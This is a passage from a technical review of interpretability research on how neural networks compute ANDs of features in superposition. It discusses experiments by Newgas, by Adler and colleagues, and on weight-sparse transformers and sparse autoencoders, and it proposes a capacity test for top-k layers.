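Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 ReLU units on the universal AND. Each of the 100 features had its own input, and three were active at a time. A linear readout had to recover the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of features. In most pairs neither feature is active, so Newgas weighted the loss to give equal importance to pairs with zero, one and two active features.

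In the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, each unit takes input from a random subset of the features, but the trained units take input from every feature. In a representative trained unit, about three quarters of the weights are near 0.1 and the rest are near −0.25. The readout for an AND of two features uses the signs of each unit's weights on those features, as it does for a layer of random Gaussian weights.

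Newgas argues that dense weights reduce noise because each readout can average over more units. By an approximate calculation, the variance of the error is of order s²/n for the dense circuit and s/(√n · (log m)²) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit has the lower variance if s grows more slowly than √n/(log m)². These formulas are of little use for a layer of this size, because with 100 features and 1,000 units, the formula for the sparse construction would have even the sparse circuit's units each read 67% of the features.

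Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, is another reason for dense circuits. Two weights of 0.5 can carry the same signal as one weight of 1 at half the penalty. Even with 4,950 units, enough to give every AND its own unit, the network still spread each AND over the whole layer.

The first layer barely needs training. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, and the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. So the experiment mainly shows that the ANDs are decodable, since nothing after the readout uses them. The readout also has 10 million weights. Newgas says the model does not approach the limits of Adler and Shavit, because it restricts the number of units but not the number of weights.

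Every unit contributes to all 4,950 ANDs, so the unit reuse is 4,950, but it is this high only because each code is the entire layer. The circuit would also work poorly in a top-k layer, because with the representative weights and small bias in Newgas's worked example, three active features turn on about 420 of the 1,000 units, and a much smaller k would remove many of the units that the readout averages over.

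The circuit also depends on sparse inputs. When about ten or more features were active, training tended towards solutions that failed to compute the ANDs, particularly if the layer had no more units than inputs. Some of these solutions output 0.4 times the sum of the two features.

### Learned channels

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for output channels in networks trained on chosen ANDs. One network had 16 inputs, 16 ReLU units and a single output, which had to be true if at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to one AND.

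The two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights across the units with a positive effect on the output, as output channels require. The AND of inputs 3 and 11 had a channel of six units, one of which belonged to the channels of four ANDs. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, shared only two channel units. Units with a negative effect responded when only one input of a pair was active, which provided a further check.

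Adler and colleagues recovered the list of ANDs from the channels in the weights. They matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar in absolute value, and with enough training data this almost always gave the whole list. The trained network clearly computes the ANDs and uses them for its output. But it had twice as many units as ANDs, so it could have given each AND its own unit. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping channels anyway because there are many more ways to arrange them than to arrange separate ones.

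They then increased the number of ANDs until training failed. These networks had 32 inputs, ANDs of four inputs each, and 16, 32 or 64 units. In all three sizes, errors began to appear at about one AND per unit. A simple count of the positive weights explains this point. About half of the units have a positive effect on the output, and about half of the weights into these are positive. If each AND needs four positive weights in every unit of its channel, n units with 32 inputs have room for an average of

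32n / (16m')

channel units per AND. With 32 units and 32 ANDs, this is two. The trained networks reached this number, and errors began once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2. Random signs would already give an average of one. Once the channels no longer fitted, training did not find another way to compute the ANDs.

This is the closest of these experiments to a capacity test, but the networks failed well before the counting limit. Specifying 32 ANDs of four inputs takes about 370 bits if their order doesn't matter. The network with 32 units has about 1,100 weights, so it needs to store only about a third of a bit per weight, and each real-valued weight can hold much more. The networks were limited by the type of channel that training produced. Adler and colleagues say that these networks do not really achieve superposition, but that networks trained on smaller ANDs can handle many more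 of them.

The single output also makes the task easier, because the network only has to detect that at least one AND is true. A layer that passes its results on has to keep them distinguishable.

### Sparse weights and top-k layers

Larger trained networks provide less direct evidence. Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For several simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model uses these parts.

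Circuit size, the number of parts one task needs, does not determine how much units are reused, because small circuits can overlap a lot or not at all. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, but notes that one weight can take part in many circuits. Forcing weights to zero leaves each unit with fewer inputs, so these models are poorly suited to finding the maximum reuse.

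The most common trained top-k layers are probably those in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in language models. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activation vector from a few active units in a much wider layer. It is designed so that ideally each unit stands for one feature, which is a unit reuse of 1. The overlapping codes are in the activation vector, which does not follow a top-k rule.

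Autoencoders can still help check whether random codes are a realistic assumption. Borobia and colleagues analysed 24 published autoencoders, many of them with a top-k rule, and 16 weight matrices taken directly from a language model. All 40 sets of directions had more interference than random codes of the same shape, between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. They also needed 4 to 40 fewer active features than random codes before at least one feature became unrecoverable by any linear readout with a threshold. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the extra interference seems to come from what the model learned.

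Capacities calculated for random codes may therefore be too high for real features. This comparison assumes that the autoencoder's directions are the model's features, which is uncertain. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

None of these experiments tests how many chosen ANDs a trained top-k layer can compute, and there appears to be no published measurement of this. A fairly small test could use a layer with 1,000 input units and 1,000 output units, of which at most 20 stay on, and 2,000 features with two active at a time. With five units per feature and ten per AND, the Willshaw-style design from the previous section would compute roughly 6,900 chosen ANDs, and each output unit would belong to about 69 of them. The counting limit for one-bit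 weights is about 48,000 ANDs. An experimenter could add ANDs until training failed, to see whether the most ANDs the trained layer could compute was below both figures or between them.
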